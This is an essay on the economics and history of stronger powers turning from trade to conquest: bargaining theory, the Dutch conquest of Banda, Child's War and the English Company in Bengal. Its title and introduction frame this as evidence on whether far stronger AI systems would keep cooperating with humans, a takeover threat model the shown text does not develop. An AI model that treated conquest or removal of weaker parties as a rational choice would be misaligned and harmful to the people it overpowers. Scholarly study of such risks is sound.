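# When stronger powers stopped trading and started conquering: the historical record and what it says about AI and humans

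## How a stronger power weighs trade against conquest

For generations, the English East India Company bought cloth and silk in Bengal, and French and British traders bought furs from the peoples around the Great Lakes. The trading partners were unequal in power, but both sides profited. Both trades ended in conquest, which here means taking political control of a people or territory by force or the threat of force.

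In many places, Europeans arrived as merchants and later turned to conquest, but Siam and Japan traded with the same empires and kept their independence. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why a power that gains from trade might turn to force. Since about 2020, writers on artificial intelligence have also used the colonial cases to argue over whether AI systems much stronger than humans would keep cooperating with them. Analyzing these cases takes a little arithmetic and some bargaining theory, most of which scholars developed to explain wars between states, not the behavior of trading companies.

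### When conquest pays

A power that trades with a weaker neighbour earns something from the trade every year. If it took the place over it could tax it instead, but it would then have to pay for garrisons, officials and the suppression of revolts, also every year, and it would have to pay for the war once, at the start. Conquest pays when the yearly gain from ruling, less the cost of holding the place, exceeds the gain from trade by enough to repay the war. Write R for the yearly revenue from ruling, H for the yearly cost of holding, T for the yearly gain from trade, W for the cost of the war and r for the rate of interest. Then conquest pays when

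(R − H − T) / r > W

Dividing a yearly sum by r converts it to a lump sum. At 5% interest, a loan of 100 pays 5 a year for as long as it stands, so a permanent income of 5 a year is worth 100 today.

In an example with invented numbers, trade brings the stronger power 10 a year. Rule would bring in 18 a year but cost 9 a year to maintain, leaving 9, so trade is more profitable even before the cost of a war. If the cost of maintaining rule falls to 5, perhaps because the power has learned to recruit soldiers locally, rule nets 13, which is 3 a year more than trade. At 5% interest, that extra income is worth 60, so a war costing 40 would be profitable.

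The stronger power was equally greedy in both halves of the example, and its opinion of its trading partner did not change. So a century of peaceful trade is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. It may only show that conquest was not yet profitable. The result is also sensitive to the numbers. At 10% interest, the extra 3 a year is worth 30 and the war no longer repays its cost, so a power that wants its money sooner has less reason to conquer. A fall in the profits of trade gives it more reason. If T drops from 10 to 6 while everything else stays as it was at first, rule again yields 3 a year more than trade. Anderson and McChesney's "raid or trade" model of relations between Native Americans and white settlers compares fighting with negotiating in much the same way. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, restates the model and applies it to wars among the Plains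 peoples.

The formula treats victory as certain, which it seldom is. If a failed attack costs the full 40 but leaves the trade running, the stronger power needs at least a two-in-three chance of winning for war to be worthwhile. If a failed attack also ends the trade for good, it needs a chance of about 92%, because it is risking an income of 10 a year to gain 3 more. A valuable trade that would not survive a war therefore gives the weaker side some protection while the outcome is in doubt.

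### Why a bargain should still exist

All this explains why a power might prefer conquest to trade on existing terms, but not why it would go to war when it could take tribute instead. In the example, conquest leaves the stronger power 20 better off than trade does (60 less the 40 that the war costs), and 20 today is worth 1 a year. If the weaker side offered a tribute of 2 a year on top of the usual trade, both sides would do better than by fighting, since a defeated weaker side would hand over 18 a year and would also have had a war on its own soil. Any tribute between 1 and 18 a year suits both of them better than war.

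The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that any account of war between rational parties must explain what stopped them from settling without a fight. War destroys value, so both sides could always have reached the same final division peacefully and kept what the fighting destroyed. The formula above shows only that one side expected to gain more from war than it would lose, which doesn't explain why the two sides failed to settle.

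Fearon gives the example of two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, half of $100 less the $20, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and the costs of war to A and B are a and b, measured as shares of what is in dispute. Both sides then prefer to war any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

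The range does not disappear when the sides are unequal. Give one player a 90% chance of winning and keep the $20 cost. Fighting is now worth $70 to the strong player and less than nothing to the weak one, and every split that gives the strong player more than $70 still beats war for both. Inequality decides who gets the larger share, and it can make the weak player's share miserable, but it does not by itself make anyone fight. (At the far extreme the model has less to offer. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's model to AI, excludes systems dramatically stronger than humans, because conflict would cost them almost nothing.)

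### Three ways for the bargain to fail

Fearon finds three explanations that pass his test in principle: private information, indivisible goods and commitment problems. He puts little weight on indivisible goods.

Private information is what each side knows about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. The stronger side may therefore have to decide how much to demand without knowing how hard the weaker side would fight. A larger demand gains more if the weaker side gives way, but it also makes the weaker side more likely to fight. Fearon shows that the best demand usually carries some risk of war, provided that war would not do too much harm to the stronger side. The stronger side can't find out how resolute its opponent is by asking, because any opponent, resolute or not, would give whatever answer led to the smallest demand.

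The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is one of his cases. Russian leaders were sure they could beat Japan and refused one Japanese compromise after another, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a clearer view of what its untried army could do. It could not prove this to the Russians without revealing how it meant to fight, and they would have had no reason to take its word. A weaker side may also fight a war it expects to lose, to show others that it is hard to subdue. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses this concern for reputation to explain why threats by strong states against much weaker ones so often fail, and argues that military strength makes the information problems worse.

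This probably applies less to old trading partners than to strangers. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), replying to Fearon, Robert Powell points out that ignorance explains long conflicts poorly, since after some years of fighting each side knows what the other can do. He adds that learning can make war more likely. Britain in 1939 became more willing to fight Germany as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Merchants who have lived in a port for three generations know a great deal about its rulers' money, quarrels and soldiers, and some of what they know would help an invader.

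Indivisible goods are things that the parties cannot share, such as a throne or a holy place. When a dispute is over such a good, there may be no division that both sides prefer to war. Fearon doubts that this happens often, because one side can nearly always compensate the other with money or a concession in another dispute. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell argues that even if only one side can have the good, and one of them would win a war for it six times in ten, both would do better to draw lots at the same odds than to fight. But the loser of the draw would refuse to hand the good over. Indivisibility is therefore a case of Fearon's remaining explanation, that the sides cannot rely on each other to keep an agreement.

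### Why a growing gap makes promises hard to believe

A commitment problem arises when a bargain would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. This can happen even when both sides are honest, understand the situation fully, and wish the bargain could hold.

Take two powers that share a revenue of 100 a year, and let each of them count a payment due next year as worth 5% less than one due now. The whole stream is then worth 2,000. This year the two are evenly matched. Next year the trading power will have grown so strong that it would win a war nine times in ten, and it will stay that strong. A war costs the local ruler 100. (These numbers are invented as well, but the reasoning is that of Fearon's model.)

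If the ruler fought next year, he would have a one-in-ten chance of keeping an income stream worth 2,000. That chance is worth 200, and the war would cost him 100, so fighting would leave him with 100 on average. An income of 5 a year is also worth 100. The trading power will therefore be able to demand 95 of every 100, and the ruler will give way because fighting would get him no more.

This year, while the odds are even, the trading power would like to avoid a war, so it offers generous terms. The most it can hand over now is this year's entire revenue, 100. It can also promise to be generous in later years, but both sides know how much it will be able to take by then, and nobody can make it keep its word. The ruler can therefore rely only on 100 now and 5 a year afterwards, worth 195 in total. Fighting now gives him an even chance of the whole stream, worth 900 after subtracting the cost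 of the war, so he fights. A permanent equal split would have been worth 1,000 to him, and both sides would have preferred it to war.

In this model, the side that is losing ground attacks first. Fearon stresses that it fears a future attack less than the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. The stronger side can still end up conquering the weaker one, whether or not the weaker one fights. A ruler may not fight because he misjudges the trend or cannot hold his followers together. He then gives in to larger demands each time his position weakens, and ends with 5 of the 100. If the demands extend to his courts, army and taxes, he has been conquered by threat, with hardly a battle. If he does fight and loses, he has been conquered by war, and the victor can truthfully say that the other side started it. Which side fired first is therefore poor evidence of what caused a colonial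 war.

The speed of a shift in power matters more than the size of the gap between the two sides. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift within one round of bargaining outweighs what both sides save by avoiding war. If war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute and both sides are patient, the stronger side's chance of winning must rise by more than 25 percentage points in a single round for bargaining to break down. If the same shift happens gradually, the weaker side can make a small concession at each step, so that fighting never becomes the better option. These concessions may keep the peace, but they don't protect the weaker side's independence.

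Some concessions themselves suddenly shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they believed he would use the advantage to press for more. Powell's examples of things that suddenly shift the odds are a mountain pass, a ridge and a river. A licence to build a fort at a trading post could do the same. Fearon mentions that a rising power can make its promise believable again by giving away some of its new strength or letting the other side make a matching gain. An outside party strong enough to punish a broken promise would also make the promise more believable, and a jealous rival sometimes plays this role unintentionally.

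The commitment problem can also make the stronger side start the war. Powell shows that a state may attack because staying armed against a rival forever would cost more than one war to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In the first example, if the trading power must spend 4 of its yearly 10 on forts and warships to protect its merchants from the people they deal with, trade brings only 6. Rule is then better by 3 a year, even at the old holding cost of 9. Neither side would need the forts if each could believe the other's promise to leave it alone.

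### When those who choose the war do not pay for it

So far this section has treated each side as a single actor that takes all the gains from war and bears all the losses. Fearon makes that assumption deliberately. He sets aside the case of leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he thinks it very important in practice. For trading empires it may be the most important case. Chartered companies ran much of the trade. These were trading firms to which a state had given a monopoly and often the right to keep soldiers, make treaties and wage war. Their directors were in Europe, months away by sea, so an agent on the spot (an employee, officer or settler far from the centre) could start a war before the directors knew there was a quarrel.

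In the first half of the first example, trade brings 10 a year and rule nets 9. Conquest would therefore cost the stronger power 1 a year for ever, worth 20, plus 40 for the war. But if a commander on the spot can keep a tenth of the revenue from ruling, pays nothing towards the army and gets nothing from the ordinary trade, the conquest is worth 36 to him. He will rationally start a war that costs his own side as a whole 60.

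In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Jackson and Morelli measure how a leader's incentives for war differ from his country's. They divide the leader's share of the gains from war by his share of what is at risk, and call the result political bias. A leader with a bias of 1 faces the same balance of gain and loss as his country. If both leaders are unbiased and the two sides can make binding treaties, some payment will always prevent war. If one or both leaders are biased enough, there may be no such payment. An opponent must offer a leader with little to lose nearly all the spoils he expects, and will not pay that much if it has a fair chance of winning spoils of its own.

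Their result implies that as the stronger side's victory becomes certain, the weaker side can no longer hope for spoils of its own, and there is again a payment that would buy off even a badly biased leader, provided that a treaty can bind him. So bias alone does not explain the conquest of a hopelessly outmatched people. The explanation also requires the commitment problem, in which the weaker side pays off one commander but nothing binds the next.

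Some of the cleanest evidence that decision-makers respond to personal risk comes from the United States Congress during the conscription-era wars of the twentieth century. *No Kin in the Game*, by McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, compared legislators who had sons of draft age with legislators who had daughters of the same age. Having a son of draft age lowered support for conscription by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the support returned once the son was too old to be called up. Voting in Washington is very different from commanding a fort on the Hooghly or the Ohio, but these legislators faced the same public question as their colleagues, and the risk to their own sons was enough to change votes.

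### Living off a people or clearing them away

Some conquerors rule for revenue, keeping the conquered people in place and living off their taxes or work. Others practice removal for land, driving people out or killing them because they want the land without them. A stronger power can weigh either kind of conquest against trade, but only rule for revenue gives it a reason to care whether its subjects prosper.

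The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, distinguished two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry and moves on. Since his victims expect to lose whatever they make, they make little, and soon there is not much to steal. A stationary bandit settles down, keeps other thieves out and steals regularly through taxes. He leaves his subjects part of what they produce, because otherwise they would stop producing it. Olson got the idea while reading about the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed his territory in the 1920s and used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

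Olson calls the stationary bandit's motive an encompassing interest. The ruler has a stake in the continued output of the people he takes from, so he has a reason not to take everything. This stake can be large enough to make public works worth funding. A ruler who collects a third of any rise in his country's income will spend on roads or irrigation until the last dollar spent raises that income by only three dollars, of which he collects one. He still sets taxes at the rate that brings him the most revenue, and he goes no higher only because that would shrink production so much that he would collect less. Olson aptly compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle in order to profit from them.

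The restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to stay. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year, and a ruler with no stake in the future behaves as a roving bandit. An official on a short posting can have just as little stake in the future, even if the company that employs him hopes to stay for a century.

Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection is stronger against a general theory of dictatorship than against applying Olson's argument to a company that answers to shareholders. Even in a company, though, the local agents may have been maximising their own profit rather than the shareholders'.

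Olson says much less about removal, but one of his remarks is relevant. He writes that hunting and gathering peoples had little reason to subjugate one another or keep slaves, since captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to cover the cost of guarding them. A conqueror can have an encompassing interest only in output it can take. Suppose that a conquered people yields 13 a year after the cost of holding them, and that settlers on the same land would yield 25. Replacing the people with settlers would bring the conqueror another 12 a year, worth 240 at 5% interest. If driving them out costs less than that, the same reasoning that favored keeping them as taxpayers now favors removing them. A power can also remove people without ruling them. Dispossession, the taking of a people's land or other property, can happen through coerced sale or by law as well as by war.

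### Five things to watch in each case

One conquest can have several of these causes, and they leave different evidence in the historical record. Five questions help to tell them apart.

1. What did force cost? This covers the war and also the yearly expense of holding the place afterwards. If cheaper force was the cause, conquest should follow soon after a change in weapons, finance or the supply of local soldiers, and should come first where holding was cheapest.
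2. What did the stronger power want? Goods that only the inhabitants would make or gather favour trade. Taxes favour rule for revenue, and land for settlers favours removal. A change in the thing wanted can end a peace of long standing while the military balance stays the same.
3. Did it need the weaker side's work and knowledge? Where only local people could grow the crop, trap the animal or run the tax office, expelling them would have destroyed the prize. The need protects them from removal but not from being ruled.
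4. Were there rivals? A competing power could sell the weaker side guns, raise the price of its goods or punish a broken treaty. It could also give the stronger power a reason to seize a place before someone else did, so the presence of rivals does not point one way in every case.
5. Who decided, and who paid? Orders from the centre forbidding a war that its own officers went on to start are the clearest sign that the two were different people. Then the sums to work out are the officers' own, and a conquest that ruined the company may have made sense to everyone who had a hand in it.

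## Armed traders in Asia, 1500 to 1700: the Banda Islands and a failed war on the Mughals

The first Portuguese to reach the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, arrived in 1512 and spent a month buying nutmeg and mace as ordinary customers. They came from Malacca, a port that Afonso de Albuquerque had taken by force the year before. According to Mostert's *Spice War* (2023), the islanders were used to foreign merchants, and the Portuguese left well pleased. The Portuguese later started building a fort there but abandoned it because the Bandanese were hostile. For the rest of the century, they bought spices on the same terms as merchants from Java.

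The sultan of Ternate, an island some 600 kilometres further north, invited the Portuguese in as allies against a neighbouring sultan, and they finished a fort there in 1523. One of their captains soon held a sultan hostage in it. In 1570 the Portuguese killed another sultan, Hairun, and his son besieged the fort for five years until the garrison surrendered. The Portuguese had brought guns to both places, but a local ruler gave them a foothold only on Ternate, and they lost it after a later sultan and his neighbours united against them.

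The Dutch came with more ships and a more ambitious plan. In 1602 their merchants merged several competing ventures into the Dutch East India Company, usually known as the VOC from its Dutch initials. Its charter gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade in Asia and the right to wage war there.

### The nutmeg contracts

Nutmeg is the seed of a tree, and mace is the seed's red covering. In 1600, only Banda, a group of small islands with perhaps 15,000 inhabitants, grew the tree for sale. The Bandanese had no king. Their villages formed competing confederations, and wealthy men called orangkaya met to settle disputes and negotiate with foreign buyers. Van Ittersum (2016), in *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands*, notes that the Bandanese were good at playing merchants off against each other, but that by 1600 they lived almost entirely by the spice trade and grew little of their own food. The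 ships that carried the nutmeg away brought them rice from Java.

The VOC could have bought nutmeg as the Portuguese had, but its directors wanted to be the only buyers so that they could control the supply and set the price in Europe. In April 1608, expecting a truce with Spain and Portugal, they told Admiral Pieter Verhoeff to build forts in the spice islands with the inhabitants' consent and to keep the trade "for ourselves alone". *Treaties, Trade and Violence* describes the standard form of treaty that VOC commanders used, in which the Company promised protection against the Portuguese and Spanish, and the local people promised their harvest at a fixed price.

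Verhoeff reached Banda in April 1609. Van Ittersum writes that the Bandanese reluctantly agreed to a fort because they feared what Verhoeff would do if they refused, but Mostert writes that the orangkaya gave no permission. Verhoeff's men landed on the island of Nera, drove off the people living there and started building. In May the Bandanese invited him to negotiate and asked him to leave his soldiers behind. He did, and the Bandanese ambushed and killed him along with several members of his council. About forty more Dutchmen died in the following days.

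His successor went to war and in August obtained a treaty that obliged the Bandanese to sell all their nutmeg and mace to the VOC. They could buy rice from Javanese merchants only with the Dutch governor's consent. Those merchants had to anchor under the guns of the new fort and hand over to the Company any spices they had bought. The treaty's terms covered all the islands, but the orangkaya of two of them, Ai and Run, had not agreed to it.

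The Bandanese went on selling to the English, the Javanese and merchants from Makassar, a port on Sulawesi. They had good reason to, since anyone who kept to a contract to sell only to the Company had to accept low prices, pay high ones and depend on it for food. On nearby Ambon, where the Company was also keeping Asian merchants out, the VOC official Artus Gijsels recorded that a load of rice that had cost 20 reals or less from foreign traders now cost 50 or 60 from the Company. The price of cloth had risen from 10 reals to 30 or 40.

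This is an unusually bad commitment problem. The Bandanese could not credibly promise to turn away better offers forever, and no single ruler could have enforced such a promise. The VOC also gave them little reason to trust it, since each round of fighting ended in a harsher treaty. English captains made things worse by encouraging resistance they could not support. In December 1616 the people of Run accepted James I as their sovereign in return for English protection, but that protection was too weak to save them.

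### The conquest of 1621

Jan Pieterszoon Coen had been on Banda as a junior merchant in 1609, the year of Verhoeff's death. By 1618 he knew he would become governor-general, the VOC's highest officer in Asia. He believed the Company would never have a monopoly while it relied on the cooperation of local rulers. His predecessor, Laurens Reael, thought too strict a monopoly would turn the Company's allies against it, and he doubted the Company was strong enough to enforce one. By the end of 1620 Reael and the other leading critics had gone home.

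The evidence suggests that the directors wanted the war on Banda and that Coen did not drag them into it. They had concluded by 1614 that they needed to conquer all of the islands, even at heavy cost to the Company and even if it destroyed the population. Coen was developing their policy when he wrote to them in October 1620 that the islands should be conquered and peopled with others. Even Gijsels, who condemned the Company's methods on Ambon as usury that God does not bless, considered the war necessary. Coen did, however, go further than the directors' instructions, in which they wrote of driving the islands' leaders out.

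Coen sailed with fifteen large ships and 1,655 men, by Mostert's count the largest force the VOC had yet assembled. Van Ittersum gives sixteen warships and nearly a thousand soldiers. On the way he stopped at Ambon, where Tepil, a leader of the VOC's oldest allies in the region, offered to mediate. Coen answered that he had seen enough of the "treacherous agreements" the Bandanese made. Tepil went along anyway and met the orangkaya of Great Banda, the largest island, several times. The orangkaya refused to accept a Dutch fort and told him they were ready to fight.

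In March 1621 Coen's troops took the lowlands within days. Most communities surrendered, but many people retreated to the mountains and fortified themselves there. Coen heard a rumour that the orangkaya, the local leaders, were planning a surprise attack, so he seized forty-seven of them and had them tortured. Three died under interrogation, and Japanese mercenaries in Dutch service executed the other forty-four. The Company shipped nearly 800 of their relatives as slaves to Batavia, its headquarters on Java. Then the rains came, and the Company's officers decided to seal off the interior and wait. When the soldiers went in, they found that thousands had died of hunger and disease.

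The conquest's death toll is uncertain. The usual estimate, which van Ittersum repeats, is that about 1,000 of the 15,000 original inhabitants remained on the islands, but the other 14,000 include people the Dutch deported and people who escaped. The historian Hans Straver puts the population of Great Banda alone at 4,500 to 5,000 in 1621. He estimates that the Dutch enslaved 1,700 of them, about 2,500 died of famine and disease, and no more than 100 died in the fighting. The two estimates are compatible only if a large majority of the Bandanese had lived on the other islands or had left since 1609. Many probably had left. Marjolein van Pagee, whose book is the subject of The Jakarta Post's *New book offers new perspective on Banda massacre* (2024), argues that many families fled before the massacre because they knew what the Dutch intended.

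Coen believed that no more than 300 people had escaped. But a Venetian living in Batavia reported in 1624 that some 500 Bandanese were in Makassar, and the Dutch governor of Ambon wrote that Makassar's ships had recently picked up another thousand. If both were right, about 1,500 had escaped, five times Coen's maximum. Families across the Moluccas still trace their descent from Banda, and some told Histori Bersama, a site that translates writing on Indonesian colonial history, that Coen had failed. But Bandanese society on the islands themselves had ended.

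### Why the Company did not simply tax them

The VOC divided the nutmeg groves into plots called perken and allotted them to Dutch planters, many of them former Company soldiers. The planters had to sell their whole crop to the VOC. Enslaved people from all over Asia did most of the work. They made up about two-thirds of the islands' population in 1638 and three-quarters, or more than 4,000 people, by the end of the eighteenth century. According to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage's *Banda Lontor*, the planter system lasted until 1873. Miske (2023), in *Between mercantile and agrarian capitalism*, considers Banda unusual because a trading company took direct control of farming there, whereas such companies normally made money by buying goods cheaply and selling them at higher prices.

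So a company that lived by trade destroyed its suppliers. Olson's stationary bandit would have spared them for the sake of their output, but the VOC's encompassing interest was in nutmeg, which other people could grow. The Company could seize trees that were already bearing, and the Dutch made enslaved Bandanese survivors teach newcomers the work. It already had ships and a slave trade with which to bring in replacements. Later in the century, the planters needed about 200 new slaves a year to maintain a workforce of 4,000. This was not cheap, but a company with a world monopoly could afford it.

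Keeping the Bandanese, on the other hand, would have meant paying to hold them down year after year, which was more expensive than using enslaved workers under armed planters. The Bandanese were sailors and merchants with customers from Java to the Aru Islands, and a fixed low price gave them all a reason to smuggle. A monopolist loses more from smuggling than a tax collector does from evasion, because the smuggled nutmeg also lowers the price of the rest.

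Size also mattered. Great Banda is about twelve kilometres long and three wide, small enough for a few thousand men to surround and empty. The clove-growing islands around Ambon were too large for that. One observer there wrote that the mountains were too steep and the inhabitants and trees too many for the Company to control. The Company made similar demands on the people there, and its methods were harsh. In 1625 its men felled some 65,000 clove trees on one peninsula, Hoamoal, to keep the crop from other buyers. After defeating the people of Hitu in 1643, it forced them down from their hilltops to live around its forts, and in the 1650s it emptied Hoamoal and scattered its people over Ambon. Most of these people lost their land and their political order, but the Company kept them as subjects and forced them to work, including at cutting down trees.

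This account makes the VOC sound more calculating than it probably was. The Dutch also wanted revenge for 1609, and hunger in the mountains killed far more people than the executioners did. Mostert doubts the older view that the Company used violence rationally, and stresses fear and mistrust on both sides. The aftermath supports him. Leaders of the main clove ports stayed away from Coen's assembly on Ambon later that year, apparently because they feared the same fate as the orangkaya. Refugees from Banda joined the Company's enemies, and by 1625 so many cloves were going to Makassar that VOC shipments to the Netherlands had stopped. The conquest secured nutmeg for the Company but contributed to a loss of cloves that lasted years. Still, Coen had already proposed repopulating the islands with new people before he sailed.

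### The English Company's war on the Mughals

The English East India Company was also willing to use force. In the 1680s it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India and was probably the richest state the Company dealt with. The conflict is known as Child's War, after Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the Company in London, and Sir John Child, its governor at Bombay. The two men were apparently unrelated.

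The Company's immediate grievance was its terms of trade in Bengal. In 1682 it had sent an agent, William Hedges, to negotiate for secure privileges there, but the talks failed. Its directors also wanted fortified bases from which local officials could not expel the Company. By 1687, with the Dutch example in mind, they were writing to their officers in India that they wanted enough military power, and enough revenue to support it, to found a lasting English dominion there.

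They had nowhere near the means to do this. The Company fielded roughly 3,300 men across all its fronts, some of them Portuguese and Indian soldiers. After fighting at Hughli, their main post in Bengal, the English had to withdraw downriver. A naval captain named Heath burned the fort at Balasore and then, as DNA India's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* recounts, retreated to Madras.

On the west coast, John Child used English strength at sea to seize merchant ships. In January 1689 two Company warships captured thirty-six vessels from a single Mughal convoy, according to Easy History, a popular history site. Sidi Yakut Khan, an admiral allied to the Mughals, responded in February by landing between 14,000 and 20,000 men on Bombay island and trapping the English in their fort. The fighting lasted about sixteen months. *The English East India Company at the Height of Mughal Expansion*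 (Hunt and Stern, 2016) describes how it left the island almost totally devastated. By one estimate, 80 to 90 percent of the inhabitants died or fled.

The Company lost to a force that the emperor Aurangzeb could spare. Joshi (2023), in *The Mughal Siege of British Bombay*, points out that most of the Mughal army was fighting the Marathas, a rising power in the hills of the Deccan, and that this war had Aurangzeb's full attention.

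In 1690 the Company's envoys prostrated themselves before Aurangzeb, asked his pardon and promised to behave better. They also agreed to a fine and to John Child's dismissal, but he died before it took effect. Old Photos Bombay (2025), a local history blog, gives the fine as 150,000 rupees; other accounts put it at 1.5 million. Aurangzeb then called off the siege and restored the Company's right to trade.

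Aurangzeb was the stronger party, and he chose trade over expulsion, probably for practical reasons. The merchants brought silver and paid customs, and Mughal ships could not protect themselves from the English at sea. Driving the Company off the coast would also have taken men he needed in the Deccan, while accepting a fine and a public apology required him to give up nothing. The Company had risked a valuable trade on a war it had little chance of winning, and it got the trade back only because Aurangzeb valued it too.

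### Whether Europeans had a military edge

Historians long explained European expansion by a "military revolution". In a review for Times Higher Education, Kinkel (2019) summarises the theory that between 1450 and 1750, guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to keep larger and better-trained armies, which required bigger bureaucracies. In this account, Europe then took these advantages overseas.

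The political scientist J. C. Sharman rejects this in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). He argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian or African states before the late eighteenth century, and that they expanded as much by deference as by domination. The big drilled armies the theory describes stayed in Europe. Overseas, private companies sent small forces, which attacked weak opponents when they found them and otherwise depended on the goodwill of powerful rulers. Europeans did control the sea, but Sharman thinks this was largely because the great land empires had little interest in fighting for it.

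Historians who stress military innovation think Sharman understates Europe's military advantage. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that constant wars with one another made European rulers unusually good at improving gunpowder weapons. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* compares the two scholars and notes that, on Hoffman's account, guns mounted on warships often let Europeans dictate terms even to Asia's great powers. Geoffrey Parker and Tonio Andrade emphasise the artillery fortress, with its angled bastions and heavy guns, which a small garrison could hold against a much larger army. Abián Cubillo, in *Una visión global sobre la Revolución Militar*, objects more narrowly that Sharman tests the military revolution theory against a definition Parker published in 1976.

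The fighting around Ambon supports parts of both positions. The VOC's opponents there bought European and Japanese firearms, used muskets very effectively from forest cover, and in 1651 surprised and took almost every Dutch fort outside Ambon and its neighboring islands. Dutch governors came to rely on local war canoes and allies because these worked better than European troops in jungle and coral. Mostert calls the European advantage "slight and relative". Yet nobody tried to storm the Company's main fortress, Castle Victoria, and as long as it stood, fleets from Batavia could arrive and reverse a losing war.

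At Bombay, too, the English captured ships almost at will and lost nearly everything on land outside their walls, but the besiegers did not take the fort. Sharman is surely right that no European company of the period could have marched inland and beaten Aurangzeb. His critics are right that ships and forts mattered a great deal. They were enough to win outright on an island three kilometres wide, and on the coast of India they allowed a company to survive a defeat. When Aurangzeb died in 1707 and his empire began to break up, the English were still in Bombay and Madras, and they had a new settlement at Calcutta, in Bengal.

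## How the East India Company came to rule Bengal, 1717 to 1765

Calcutta gave the Company a base in one of the richest manufacturing regions of Asia. Bengal's weavers made cotton and silk cloth that sold well in Europe, and the Company bought this cloth as well as raw silk and saltpetre for gunpowder. Few people in Bengal wanted English goods, so the Company paid mostly in silver. Bhattacharya (1954), who studied the province's economy from 1704 to 1740, considers it self-sufficient except for imported precious metal.

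The Mughals had helped the English settle. After a landholder named Sobha Singh rebelled in the 1690s, the Mughals let the European companies fortify their trading posts, and the English built Fort William. In 1698 the Company acquired the right to collect rents from three villages on the site. For much of the seventeenth century, the Company had followed the advice of Sir Thomas Roe, an English ambassador to the Mughal court, who thought it a mistake to seek profit through garrisons and land wars. It returned to that advice after losing Child's War.

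### The grant of 1717 and the private traders

In 1715 the Company sent an embassy to Delhi to ask for better terms. It made no progress until its doctor cured the emperor Farrukh Siyar of a serious illness. In 1717 the emperor issued a farman, or imperial grant. Banglapedia's *Farrukh Siyar's Farman* lists the terms. For a fixed payment of 3,000 rupees a year, the Company could trade in Bengal free of customs duty. The head of each English trading post could issue passes, called dastaks, that let the Company's goods through customs posts without inspection. The Company could also rent more villages around Calcutta and use the Bengal mint three days a week, if local officials agreed.

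Murshid Quli Khan, who governed Bengal, objected to the English getting 38 more villages and using the mint. The emperor had given away revenue that the governor needed, and the fixed payment never rose, however much the trade grew. Murshid Quli Khan and his successors, the nawabs of Bengal, still governed in the emperor's name, but they increasingly did as they liked.

The passes caused a worse quarrel. The grant exempted only the Company's own goods from duties, but the Company let its employees, whom it called servants, trade on their own account within Asia. They used its passes to ship their private cargoes duty-free. According to Islam's *Dastak*, the Company also sold passes at high prices to other European traders and to Indian merchants. The nawab lost customs revenue, and Bengali merchants who paid the duties had to compete with people who did not.

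Marshall (1996), in *The Origins of British Empire in India*, writes that the Company's own exports from India stayed near their 1720s level until mid-century. Private trade grew fast, and British individuals took over much of the most lucrative shipping along India's coasts and beyond. They brought little capital and borrowed heavily from Indians, so some rich Bengalis had a financial stake in British success. So many Indian merchants, craftsmen and labourers moved to Calcutta that Europeans put its population above 100,000 by mid-century, although Marshall suspects this figure is grossly exaggerated. The nawabs had reason to worry about the city because a growing share of Bengal's wealth lay in this foreign enclave, where they could not tax it.

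So the Company and its servants wanted different things from the nawab. The Company could do well under any ruler who let the cloth reach its ships, but its servants' profits depended partly on not paying the nawab's duties, and they stood to gain if he became too weak to collect them.

### A weaker emperor and a new kind of army

As the Mughal empire broke up, the governors of Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad kept their titles but fought their own wars and held on to more of their revenue. Marshall describes more recent work that finds several of these regional states prosperous and well run, although British historians used to call this period anarchy. The states' rulers hired soldiers directly and sold tax-collection rights for cash. Bankers such as the Jagat Seths, who managed the nawab of Bengal's finances, lent money against future taxes. All this made Bengal more valuable to a conqueror,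 because anyone who seized the nawab's government would get a working tax system and bankers used to lending on it, and would probably not have to fight the emperor's army to keep them.

Alivardi Khan, who took power in Bengal in 1740, spent much of the next decade fighting Maratha raiders from western India. He pressed the European companies and his own wealthy subjects for money to pay his troops, but he would not attack the English. When an adviser proposed it, he supposedly answered that a grass fire on land was hard enough to stop, and that nobody could put out one that came from the sea. *Forging the Conqueror's Sword* (Welsch, 2010) takes the story from a Bengali court history. Its author finished it after the British had taken the province, so the story may have been embellished to fit later events.

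By then, fighting had begun in southern India. Britain and France were at war, and in 1746 their war spread to the land around Madras. The French captured the town and had to return it under the peace of 1748, but the British and French companies went on fighting as allies of rival Indian princes. From 1749 the French raised troops for their princes in return for large grants of tax revenue, and the British soon did the same. Many of these soldiers were sepoys, Indian infantrymen whom the companies armed and drilled like European troops.

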